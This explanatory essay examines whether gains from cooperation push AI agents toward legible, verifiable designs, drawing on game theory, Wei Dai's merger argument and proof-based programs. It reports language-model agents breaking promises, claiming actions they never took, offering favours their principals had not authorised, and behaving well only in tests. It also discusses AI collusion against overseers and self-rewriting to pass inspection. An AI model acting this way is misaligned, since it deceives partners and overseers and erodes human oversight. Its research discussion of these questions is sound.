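# Would the gains from cooperation push advanced AI systems toward designs that others can verify?

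## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and most run on large language models. They write software, buy and sell, and negotiate with other agents for the people or companies that deploy them. Two agents can often both gain from a deal, but the deal can still fail because neither can tell whether the other will keep it. One proposed remedy is to build agents that others can inspect. A design is *legible* if another party can find out, with reasonable effort, what the system will do or pursue. It is *verifiable* if a proof or reliable test can establish this, so that the other party doesn't have to trust anyone's claims. The neural networks behind today's agents mostly meet neither standard. Could the gains from cooperation lead agents or their builders to prefer checkable designs over opaque ones? And could people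 understand those designs, or could only other AI systems do so?

### A deal that either side can break

A small board game illustrates the problem. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same language model cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, so on many boards neither can reach the far corner without the other's help. A player who reaches it scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and otherwise scores nothing. In one version, the players promise to give each other chips for later steps, but no rule enforces the promises. Once Red has all the help it needs, giving Blue a chip lowers Red's score by 5 points and brings it no benefit. Averaged over six models, players failed to hand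 over the promised chip 32% of the time. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, and it includes cases where the player had run out of chips.

Game theorists reduce such situations to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (keep the deal) or to defect (break it). The payoffs used from here on are those of Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*:

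| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B cooperates, A earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. A therefore gains one point by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both defect and get 0, although each would have had 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Repeated play can change this because a player can punish a defection in a later round, which isn't possible when the game is played only once.

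Better information about B does not by itself give A a reason to cooperate. Even if A were certain that B would cooperate, A would do better by defecting, so an agent that is perfectly legible and cooperates with everyone is easy to exploit. Legibility helps an agent only when the other side's choice depends on what it reads. Suppose B cooperates exactly when it reads A as a cooperator, and reads A correctly with probability *q*. If A cooperates, its expected payoff is 2*q* − (1 − *q*), or 3*q* − 1. If A defects, its expected payoff is 3(1 − *q*). Cooperation is the better choice once *q* exceeds two thirds, so with these payoffs even a fairly unreliable reading would be enough. But something must hold B to its rule, since B would also gain a point by defecting when A cooperates.

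### What makes a promise binding

Game theorists call an announcement cheap talk when neither making it nor breaking it carries a penalty. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models a public announcement in each of six games and then let them choose in private. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, but the experimenters had written the announcements, and ignoring someone else's words is less serious than breaking your own. A companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had three models write their own announcements over ten rounds in groups of five. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game, while Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6% of its announcements in another. Where breaches were most frequent, over 90% of them matched a private plan that the model had written before its announcement.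 In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, which produced a gap in earnings that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

A promise therefore needs something that makes it believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out becomes impossible or costly, and calls it credible when others believe it will be carried out. A *commitment device* is the means of binding oneself. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), the economist Thomas Schelling recalled the idea that led to his work on the subject: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". One of his examples is ancient enemies who exchanged hostages.

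In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a simple deposit is enough to make cooperation the better choice. Defecting gains a player one point, so suppose each player gives a referee a deposit of 1.5 points, which a defector forfeits. A lone defector now ends with 1.5 points, less than the 2 from keeping the deal. Against a defector, cooperating is also better, because a cooperator gives up 1 point while a player who defects forfeits 1.5.

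Wyse and colleagues tested an enforced contract in their board game. The players negotiated before the first move, a separate language model turned their agreement into a machine-readable list, and the game then moved the promised chips automatically. The average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum, although neither player had learned anything about the other's inner workings. The contract's form mattered a lot. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 79% of games with the machine-readable contract, 61% with no contract, and only 46% when the contract stayed in ordinary prose and a judge model interpreted it at every move.

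Commitments can be unconditional or conditional. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) illustrates the distinction with the US states that have pledged their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, provided enough other states do the same. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that commits to cooperate unconditionally gets −1 against every defector. It needs to commit instead to "I cooperate if you do", and it needs a way to tell whether the condition holds. A state can look up what other states have enacted, but an AI agent has to find out what another agent is about to do, which is why legibility matters. Programs that read each other's code before they play can include such a condition in their own code, although *Conditional Recall* (2025) cautions that this can fail if a party cannot inspect the code fully or if someone can modify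 it after the inspection.

A greater ability to commit can leave some parties worse off. Hammond and colleagues point out that it also makes threats believable, which helps extortionists.

### Merging instead of trading

Merging is a more drastic arrangement that would remove the need for later promises. The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *trade or merge?* (2008), compared AI systems with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these losses but take on agency costs, the losses that arise because managers and staff have aims of their own. Two AI systems might avoid agency costs too, through a *merger* in which they build a third system, the *successor*, to pursue an agreed compromise between their goals, and hand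 it everything they own.

In Dai's version of the compromise, the successor maximises a weighted average of the two systems' utility functions, *wU*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*)*U*<sub>B</sub>. Each utility function scores every outcome by how much that system values it, and the two systems set the weight *w* by bargaining. After the handover, neither original system has resources left to defect with, so they need to trust each other only once instead of at every exchange.

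Dai also expected the checking to be easier, because both parties can examine the successor while they build it. Proving what code an existing AI is running seemed much harder to him. This is persuasive if somebody writes down the successor's goal explicitly. If the parties instead train a neural network, they can supervise every step of the training and still not know what it will pursue. Bargaining over *w* also brings back part of the verification problem, because each side may gain by misstating its goals, which gives the other side a reason to inspect them.

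### What an agent could show

An agent seeking trust could offer evidence of its past behaviour, its code, its goals, or the limits on what it can do. Duclaux and colleagues proved a result that bears on all of these. If both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the stable outcomes (leaving aside players who randomise) are exactly those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only stable outcome is then mutual defection. So evidence is useful to the extent that an agent could not produce it and still defect.

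**Past behaviour** is the easiest evidence to collect but the weakest guide to new situations. In *When Agents Lie*, the same Claude model that kept all its announcements in one game broke 61.9% of them in another, so its clean record in the first would have misled a partner in the second. Tests have a similar weakness, because an agent that can tell a test from a real deal can behave well only in the test. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters opportunism only when the agent cannot tell the two apart.

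*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes source **code** as a written specification of how a program will behave. A partner who has the code of a simple program, and knows that it is the code actually running, can work out the program's next move or run a copy to see.

Knowing the other party's **goals** matters most for a merger, where the successor will face situations that nobody listed in advance. It helps less with a single deal than one might expect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player knows exactly what the other wants, since the payoffs are common knowledge, but both still defect.

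**Limits** on what an agent can do can stop it from cheating, but they can also stop it from keeping its word. An agent without access to the money cannot run off with it, and a chatbot that does not run again until the user writes cannot keep a promise such as "I will remind you tomorrow", even if it intends to. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied promises of this kind. With no tools and no information about their own set-up, four small open-weight models made an impossible promise, or reported an act they had not performed, in 45.9% of responses. For the frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol the figure was 4.4%. An agent can also lack the authority to make a promise. In *Trilemma* (2026), 31 of 180 agents acting for employees offered the other side a favour, and in no case had the employee who would have to honour it agreed. A partner can check limits of this sort without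 reading the network, because they lie in the agent's tools and permissions.

### Why weights do not read like code

A programmer can write a rule such as "if the price is above the budget, refuse" as a line of a program. A reader can then find that line, see what triggers it, and check whether another line overrides it. A deep learning system instead consists of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, with no line that states such a rule. To produce an output, the computer multiplies the input by some of the weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this through many layers.

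Training sets the weights, so nobody chooses them one by one. It starts from more or less random values, compares the system's outputs with the desired ones, and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The resulting weights work, but whatever corresponds to "refuse if the price is above the budget" is typically spread over a great many of them, each of which also affects other behaviour.

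Anyone with the file can see every number and run the system on any input, but they cannot translate the numbers into a statement about how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. The code that loads and runs the weights is short and readable, but it would look the same for a trustworthy agent and a treacherous one. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023), a sceptical forum post, compares AI systems reading each other's source code to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. It argues that this would require much better interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network.

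Here, an *opaque network* is a trained network whose weights do not let a given reader tell what it will do or why. The definition depends on the reader because one reader may be able to interpret weights that another cannot.

### Three routes for the pressure

A gain from being legible changes AI designs only through *selection pressure*, which is any process by which designs that gain more become more common. Hammond and colleagues regard training as the most salient selection pressure on today's systems. They also include the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban. Three channels matter for legibility.

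An agent might redesign itself to be legible to others. It would have to foresee the deals it would otherwise lose, know how to become legible without damaging its own goals, and be free to make the change. The redesign could happen quickly, and the agent would have no evident reason to make itself legible to anyone except its trading partners.

Developers might build legible agents because such agents sell. Hammond and colleagues expect incentives to build systems that can make credible commitments, since these commitments often lead to better cooperative outcomes. But what sells depends on the customer's judgement, and a customer may accept a certificate or a guarantee from the seller that doesn't require anyone to read the design.

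Competition could also push AI systems toward verifiable designs without anybody planning it. Agents whose deals go through gain resources, and their designs spread. Wei Dai later argued along these lines that AIs able to merge would outcompete the rest. However, competition can only favour designs that already exist, and it does not reliably favour cooperation. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which each generation of language-model agents inherited the successful strategies of the one before. Groups of Claude agents held cooperation at around 80 to 90%, while GPT-4 groups began near 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%.

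### What the answer depends on

With the payoffs above, verification gains each player 2 points, but only if both would otherwise defect. If both would have kept the deal anyway, verification adds nothing.

The gain from cooperation also has to exceed the *legibility cost*, meaning what a system gives up in capability or resources to become legible. Suppose a share *x* of all agents are legible, recognise one another without error, cooperate among themselves and defect against the rest. If legibility costs each of them *c* points per encounter, a legible agent earns 2*x* − *c* on average and an opaque defector earns 0. Legible agents therefore do better only when *x* is greater than *c*/2. They must make up more than 5% of the population if the cost is 0.1 points, and more than half if it is 1 point. The first legible agent has nobody to recognise it, so it does worse than an opaque defector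 however small the cost is.

Less demanding methods might also secure cooperation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists smart contracts, records of past conduct, and certificates that confirm, for example, sufficient funds without revealing the balance. Such a *substitute* secures cooperation without anyone reading the partner's design, which reduces the value of legibility to what it adds beyond the best available substitute. In Wyse and colleagues' board game, enforced contracts alone closed about half the gap between the average score and the maximum.

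Finally, it matters who can read the resulting design. A *peer* is another AI system that an agent deals with, and an *overseer* is a person or human institution responsible for the agent. Trade between agents rewards legibility to peers. It rewards legibility to overseers only where overseers approve the deals or decide which agents go on sale. Legibility to peers can even work against overseers. Duclaux and colleagues model AI agents colluding against the people who supervise them as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their experiments, this cooperation generally became more common as the programs learned more about one another.

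## Wei Dai's argument that AIs able to merge would outcompete the rest

In 2008, Dai compared trading with merging and argued that any society of AIs might voluntarily become a *singleton*, one agent that controls everything and pursues a weighted average of all the original goals. This could happen because if two AIs gain by merging, the merged AI can gain again by merging with a third. Minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves might reach nearly the same result by all adopting one combined utility function. They would need a way to check one another's rewrites, perhaps through a trusted third party. Dai noted that this process could stop at two blocs, because no third party would be left to check the rewrites.

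In this version, the original AIs can stay opaque because only the successor has to be legible, and only while the two parties are building it. The claim that competition favours legible AIs came later, from arguments about which AIs could build such a successor.

### How the handover could work, and when AIs would refuse it

Tim Freeman, who posted to the same mailing list, proposed a procedure that Dai later called secure joint construction. One AI, A, agrees to let a new machine replace it. A and a second AI, B, both watch the machine being built, so that B can see which source code goes into it. A then shuts down and gives the machine everything it owns. In a merger, both AIs hand over everything they own to the same new machine, which replaces them.

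Dai sketched this as a game. Each player sends a program to a trusted construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. Each player then decides whether to transfer its resources to the machine, which from then on makes that player's moves. Suppose the game is the Prisoner's Dilemma and both players submit the same program, which cooperates if everyone has transferred and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 2 if both transfer. A player who holds back while the other transfers faces a machine that defects, and gets at most 0. Neither player gains by holding back, even though neither has inspected the other's mind. Dai acknowledged that the scheme assumes the construction technology exists.

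In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, posted less than two months after the first post, Dai (2008) gave two examples of mergers that rational AIs would turn down. In one, an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another with staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. They cannot both succeed, but a destructive war or an even split would leave both with 0, so they have a reason to make a deal. A successor that maximises the sum of the two scores will pursue whichever goal has the better chance, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the less likely goal can foresee this and will refuse to merge.

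A commenter later suggested fixing this by having the two AIs first hand over their power to a successor, then toss a coin that both trust. The successor would pursue only the winner's goal. The handover comes first because an AI that still had its resources after losing the toss would have a strong incentive to back out.

The second example concerns beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe and can try combinations at $1 each. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. On its own, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its combination, so it would try it. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each combination a 45% chance, expects only 1.35, and leaves the safe shut. The two AIs therefore prefer to stay separate.

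Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) examines the general problem of building a machine to act for two parties with different beliefs. It derives a rule that any efficient policy for the machine must follow. The machine must use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party. Over time, it must also shift priority toward the party whose beliefs better predict what it observes. This removes the averaging that made the successor give up on the safe. But the parties must now put their beliefs into the machine as well as their goals, so each side has more to inspect.

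### The argument in steps

Dai returned to the subject in 2019 with a post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. It partly answered the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared humanity's future among far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer and mostly need their neighbours to respect property rights, so Hanson wanted the same law to keep the peace among AIs and protect people. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need law among themselves. He also argued that a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs, which poses a problem for AIs that humans can shut down.

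The full argument is spread over the posts and Dai's replies to commenters. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AIs can gain a great deal from cooperating, and the difficulty of enforcing deals is a large part of what stands in the way.
2. AIs that merge avoid most of this difficulty, because afterwards neither party has resources left to cheat with.
3. To merge well, an AI must be able to separate its goals from the rest of its workings, so that the parties can build those goals into a successor.
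4. Some possible designs have separable goals and are nearly as intelligent as the best designs that lack them.
5. Developers or competition will sooner or later find these designs.
6. AIs with separable goals will therefore outcompete the others.

One commenter challenged the first step, arguing that people often fail to cooperate because they can't agree how to divide the gains, and that AIs would face the same obstacle. The commenter's examples were two children fighting over a toy and a couple arguing about the dishes. Dai thought enforcement was usually the bigger problem and pointed to large companies, where no enforceable agreement can stop staff from shirking, playing office politics or building private empires.

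The commenter's other example was war, which should not happen if both sides know who would win. Dai replied with a case in which everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each side. Both would do better to settle the matter by rolling a ten-sided die. But if A loses the roll, it can attack anyway. B then stays independent only if it wins both the roll and the war, a chance of one in a hundred, so it has little reason to accept the die. The two sides can easily find a fair bargain, and it fails only because nothing enforces it. The example supports the first step, but it supports a court or a deposit just as well as a merger.

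### Goals tangled into a network

The most important objection in the 2019 comments was to the third step. Even an AI that behaves as if it were maximising a utility function may hold that function in a neural network, in a form that nobody can easily write down.

Dai first replied that nobody has to write down the AIs' utility functions. Two AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that encode these functions and have their successor optimise a weighted average of the outputs. They would probably still need to look inside the networks to decide the weights.

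Dai then considered a stronger form of the objection. An AI's goals might be too intertwined with the rest of it for anyone to separate, and separating them might get harder as the AI gets smarter, so that the AI itself never manages it. Dai saw no clear reason why there wouldn't also be AIs with cleanly separable goals and nearly the same intelligence. Those AIs could merge with each other, coordinate better, and outcompete the rest.

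Hanson found the claim of vastly better coordination implausible. Dai replied that developers or evolution will eventually explore far more kinds of mind than biology has, that some of those minds are bound to coordinate much better than humans do, and that coordination is valuable enough for the search to aim for it. Most of the argument depends on this reply, which rests on a guess about designs that nobody has built. Dai conceded that the winning designs might have to give up coordination for something else, but did not expect this without a specific reason. Deep learning may provide one. The most capable agents of 2026 are trained networks, which developers adopted because training produced abilities that nobody knew how to write by hand. If separable goals greatly reduce capability, the fourth step of the argument fails, however large the space of possible minds is.

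Goals can also be separable without being readable. A commenter in a later discussion pointed out that a successor could run both AIs' value networks on each possible situation and add the two scores. The AIs would then merge without understanding each other's goals, and a human overseer would understand no more than before. If this works, competition would favour AIs built from detachable parts, though each part could remain opaque.

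Such a merger gives each side a reason to lie. In another exchange with Dai, a former OpenAI researcher imagined an AI that demands more cake because it gets very angry without it. The AI could bluff at first and then rewrite itself to make the claim true, so that an honest inspection would confirm the exaggerated goal. Dai suggested basing the bargain on each AI's original goals, which the parties could infer from its training and earlier behavior. The researcher doubted that this would work between equals, because greater intelligence would help an AI deceive as well as detect deception. Dai's last suggestion was a secure handshake in which each AI reveals its internals only if the other does the same. This would let two AIs agree to be honest, but it would not expose a goal that one of them had rewritten beforehand.

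### Taking the benefits without paying

Another commenter questioned whether cooperation is a competitive advantage. Evolution has not filled the world with cooperative organisms, the commenter argued, even though they would avoid the losses of fighting over resources. Selection favors genes that spread themselves, so if an organism can take the benefits of cooperation without giving up resources of its own, its descendants will outcompete the cooperators.

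Dai agreed that the naive model is wrong and said that "cooperation" in the argument means cooperation through a mechanism that makes it mutual. An AI that hands its resources to a successor only when its partner does the same cannot lose them to a free rider. This answers the objection for mergers, but only if the mechanism works. A third commenter said it could fail because an AI could choose which code to show based on how it wants to influence the reader. An AI that believes the code it is shown is then open to exploitation, and an AI that always shows its real code may be too.

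Dai also proposed a way to cut coordination costs that doesn't require readable goals. Companies normally stop growing at some point because coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) argued that copies of one AGI, an artificial general intelligence able to do most human work, could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than any company does today. The copies might all serve a single person, and they would not need explicit utility functions. This weakens the case for step six. A firm staffed by thousands of copies of one opaque network already has much of the internal trust that a merger is meant to create, so competition could favour large fleets of identical systems over legible ones. Separate owners would still need a way to trust each other's fleets.

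### Why simple values would gain most

In 2023 Dai replied to the sceptical forum post that had likened reading source code to looking at MRI scans. By then it was clear that the leading AI systems did not contain explicit utility functions, and Dai extended the argument in two ways. The first was that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly builds better versions of itself, is likely to eventually produce a utility function or some other stable and explicit representation of values. Explicit values make an AI harder to manipulate, make its goals less likely to drift from one version to the next, and make coordination easier. Only the last of these advantages depends on making deals, so an AI might make its values explicit even if it never expected to trade.

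The second extension was that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and jointly build successors whose values are a compromise. Dai expected this to be much easier for them, and to take far fewer resources, than the nearest human equivalent, which may be raising children together. But if the successor is itself a trained network, the parties again have to check something that neither of them can read.

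Dai added that AIs with simple values, such as a paperclip maximiser, have an advantage on both counts, and called this bad news for AI risk. A single countable goal is easy to write down, preserve through a redesign and verify in a successor. An AI that cares about many things in context-dependent ways, as people do, has to give up some of those values to become as easy to check.

The former OpenAI researcher at first doubted that AIs with explicit goals would be competitive enough for this to matter, but then thought of human parallels. Companies come close to having an explicit goal, shareholder value, which helps them raise money and acquire each other. A dictatorship could join a small ruling council if its dictator got a seat, while a democracy would be divided over giving its current leader so much power. The researcher concluded that having legible goals matters more for merging than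 strictly maximising expected utility. Dai worried that people, and AIs loyal to them, would feel pressure to simplify their values to join the winning coalition before they had worked out what those values should be. The researcher replied that few existing agents want simpler goals, so they all have a reason to limit this kind of competition together. They would need a way to enforce that agreement.

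### What a legible rewrite would cost, and who could read it

In June 2012, a LessWrong participant reasoned that a self-modifying agent might want to make its code easier to inspect so that others would trust it, and then raised two problems.

The first problem was that an agent cannot turn just any algorithm into a more readable one. If it rewrote itself as a regular expression, a simple formula for matching patterns in text, anyone could check it, but it could do only what regular expressions can do. Limiting one's own thinking in that way seemed dangerous to the participant. The second problem was that an agent that wants to be legible has to know what method the other party will use to read its code. Two agents could meet, explain their methods and rewrite themselves to match, but the participant suspected that this could not go on for long, since each adjustment to one partner's method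 might use up the flexibility needed for the next partner.

Another participant suggested that an agent could refrain from obscuring its code. That takes little effort, but it does little for a trained network, which is hard to read even though nobody tried to hide anything in it. A more substantial answer was that an agent only has to commit to the behaviour it needs to coordinate. It can adopt a plainly written strategy for one situation, follow it until the situation ends, and then return to its usual, more complicated way of deciding. The first participant accepted that an agent needs only a transparent "cooperation routine", but still feared using one, because the routine might contain a flaw and the other side might already have set hidden sub-agents to look for it.

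This answer makes it much easier for an agent to become legible. It also changes what competition would select for, because an agent that can cooperate through a small readable routine has no reason to make the rest of itself readable. Such a routine may be enough for a single deal, but not for a merger, because the merged successor has to act in situations that no routine covers.

### An illustration: when redesign pays

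The earlier calculation, in which legible agents had to exceed a share of *c*/2, assumed that opaque agents get no points and that every legible agent can read every other. A slightly larger model, again with invented numbers, drops both assumptions. A verified deal still gives each side 2 points, and being legible still loses an agent *c* points per encounter. In this model, *q* is the share of possible partners that are legible and able to check, and *V* is the number of points an agent can get without being legible, through reputation, deposits or other substitutes.

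A legible agent earns 2 with a share *q* of its partners and falls back on *V* with the others, so it averages 2*q* + (1 − *q*)*V* − *c*. An opaque agent earns *V* throughout. Redesign therefore pays if

*q*(2 − *V*) > *c*.

Dividing by 2 − *V* gives the share of legible partners that an agent needs before the change is worthwhile:

| Payoff without legibility (*V*) | Legibility cost (*c*) | Redesign pays if *q* is above |
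|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1, so never |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the population has two stable states. If everyone is opaque, the first agent to become legible ends with −0.5 instead of 0 and has reason to change back. If everyone is legible, each agent earns 1.5, and one that turned opaque would save 0.5 but lose deals worth 2. All the agents prefer the legible state, but none of them can bring it about alone. Between the two states, the outcome depends on how many agents start out legible. At 20%, legible agents do worse than opaque ones, and their share shrinks toward zero. At 30%, they do better, so more agents become legible, and the advantage grows with each one.

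Dai's argument barely covers this start-up problem, partly because a merger can avoid it. Two AIs that negotiate first and then jointly build a legible successor don't need anyone else to take part. For that pair *q* is 1, and the project is worthwhile whenever 2 − *V* exceeds *c*. A developer that has to choose a design before it knows its customers' trading partners must instead go by the *q* of the whole market. A very large developer could try to pass the threshold alone by releasing enough legible agents at once. But if those agents are copies of one system, they may already trust each other, which raises *V* in their dealings with each other and reduces the reward for legibility.

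The threshold rises further because *q* counts only the partners that can read a particular agent's format. Suppose 40% of all agents are legible, half of them in one format and half in an incompatible one. Each legible agent then has a *q* of 0.2, below the 0.25 it needs, so both formats die out, although a single format shared by all the legible agents would have survived. Agents with simple values probably have a lower *c*, so they could spread from a smaller initial share than agents whose values are hard to spell out.

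Substitutes for legibility, such as better reputation systems and deposits, have the opposite effect. If they raise *V* from 0 to 1.5 while *c* stays at 0.5, the legible state becomes unstable, and even a population already in it would have no reward for staying.

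## Programs that read each other's code before they play

Dai's argument assumes that agents able to inspect one another will find a way to cooperate. Game theorists have worked out how inspection can produce cooperation between small programs and when it fails to. In their setting, each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs one move, cooperate or defect. The players cannot change the move afterwards, so submitting a program commits each player to whatever it outputs, which can depend on the other program's code.

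Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, just as two players who defect are in the ordinary game. But when programs can read each other's code, the game also has equilibria in which both players cooperate, even though it is played only once.

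### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text matches its own character for character and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. This works without a deposit, a referee or a second round.

In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. P. McAfee described programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, named them CliqueBots and pointed out that two of them defect against each other if their code differs by a single variable name. A population of such programs would resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A list of approved programs would let each one cooperate with more partners,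 but somebody would have to choose the list in advance.

CliqueBot also doesn't reward legibility. A computer can check whether two files of weights match without anyone understanding what the weights do, so two agents running the same opaque network could use this rule as easily as two short programs. Their cooperation would end if only one of them were updated, because the files would no longer match.

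### Why simulation loops

A more flexible program, A, might run the other program, B, to see what it will do. But if B also decides its move by running its opponent, B runs A, that copy of A runs B again, and so on without end, so neither program ever produces a move.

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, describes Caspar Oesterheld's way to keep two such programs from simulating each other forever. Each program cooperates without running the other with some small probability, say 1%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. Each layer of simulation then has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about 100 layers on average. The last layer cooperates, and each layer above it copies that move, up to the two real programs. The drawback is that the program also cooperates with a defector 1% of the time.

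### Cooperating only on proof

A program can also reason about the other's code without running it. DupocBot, which Critch and colleagues named for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches every proof up to a fixed length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues earlier studied a version with no limit on proof length, which they called FairBot.

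No opponent can exploit DupocBot. It cooperates only if it has found a proof that the other program will cooperate, and a sound proof system proves only true statements. DupocBot therefore never gets −1 by cooperating with a program that defects. This guarantee holds only if the opponent is running the code that DupocBot received.

When two DupocBots meet, they cooperate if the limit on proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This condition seems to make any proof endlessly circular, in which case both searches would fail and both programs would defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, around 95% predicted defection.

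The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement. Let C be the statement "both programs cooperate". If C had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make C true. This follows from the code alone, so the proof system can prove "if C is provable, then C is true". By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove C.

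The argument avoids the endless circle by using a sentence that refers to itself. Leaving aside the lengths of the proofs, it goes as follows:

1. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then C". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.
2. Suppose S is provable. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that S is provable. Combining this with S itself gives a proof of C.
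3. So if S is provable, C is provable too, and the programs' code then makes C true. In short, if S is provable, then C.
4. But this is exactly what S states, so the reasoning so far is a proof of S.
5. S is therefore provable, and from S it follows that C is true.

The whole argument is a finite proof of C. If the length limit is large enough to allow this proof, both DupocBots find it and cooperate. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough limit exists but have not computed it.

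Unlike CliqueBot, these programs can cooperate with programs written differently. Barasz and colleagues showed that two FairBots cooperate even if they use different programming languages and, in many cases, different proof systems. This would ease the problem of incompatible formats, which can keep legible agents from recognising one another. Programs can also cooperate when their choices are partly random. Critch and colleagues considered programs that cooperate with probability *p* after proving that the other will cooperate with at least that probability. When two of them play, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*p* − 1, or 80% when *p* is 0.9.

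### What proof-based programs reward

DupocBot defects against a program whose code is too tangled for a proof of cooperation within the limit, even if that program would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBots therefore reward *legible* cooperation and give nothing to "spaghetti code". DupocBots also cooperate with any program that cooperates with legible cooperators. This is the purest form of the selection pressure toward verifiable designs, because the reward depends on what the other side can prove. Critch and colleagues left open under what conditions a population containing DupocBots would evolve until every member rewarded legibility.

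Reading the other program's code can also destroy cooperation. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Löb's theorem applies to it as well, this time with "both programs defect" as the self-fulfilling statement. Two CupodBots with a short search find no such proof, so they cooperate and get 2 each. If they can search far enough, they find one, so both defect and get 0. Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues showed that CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, so CupodBot loses a point and DupocBot gets 3.

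These programs are only a few lines long, yet people with the full source code still predict their behavior wrongly. Critch and colleagues included an exercise, marked easy, about a program that defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, the other defects", and wrote that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, given a large enough limit, it defects against everyone. If the program defects, "I cooperate" is false, and in logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true. A proof that the program will defect is therefore also a proof of the statement the program is looking for, which again makes the prediction self-fulfilling. So code that another program can read reliably may still mislead a human overseer.

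### Eight programs in competition

An equilibrium shows that cooperation can last once it exists. It does not show that a population would get there. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with a library of eight programs, several of which simulate the other program against a fixed opponent:

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Makes the move the other program would make against CooperateBot |
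| DBot | Makes the opposite of the move the other would make against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates if the other would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the other would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the other would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |
| DupocBot | Cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with it |
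| CupodBot | Defects if it finds a proof that the other will defect against it |

Running the proof searches would take far too long, so the researchers proved what each program would do against each of the others and checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. For two of the 36 pairings, the outcome depends on an unsolved question in logic. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates would fail. To predict that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot needs a proof that this search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the length limit. The main results assume that no such proof fits.

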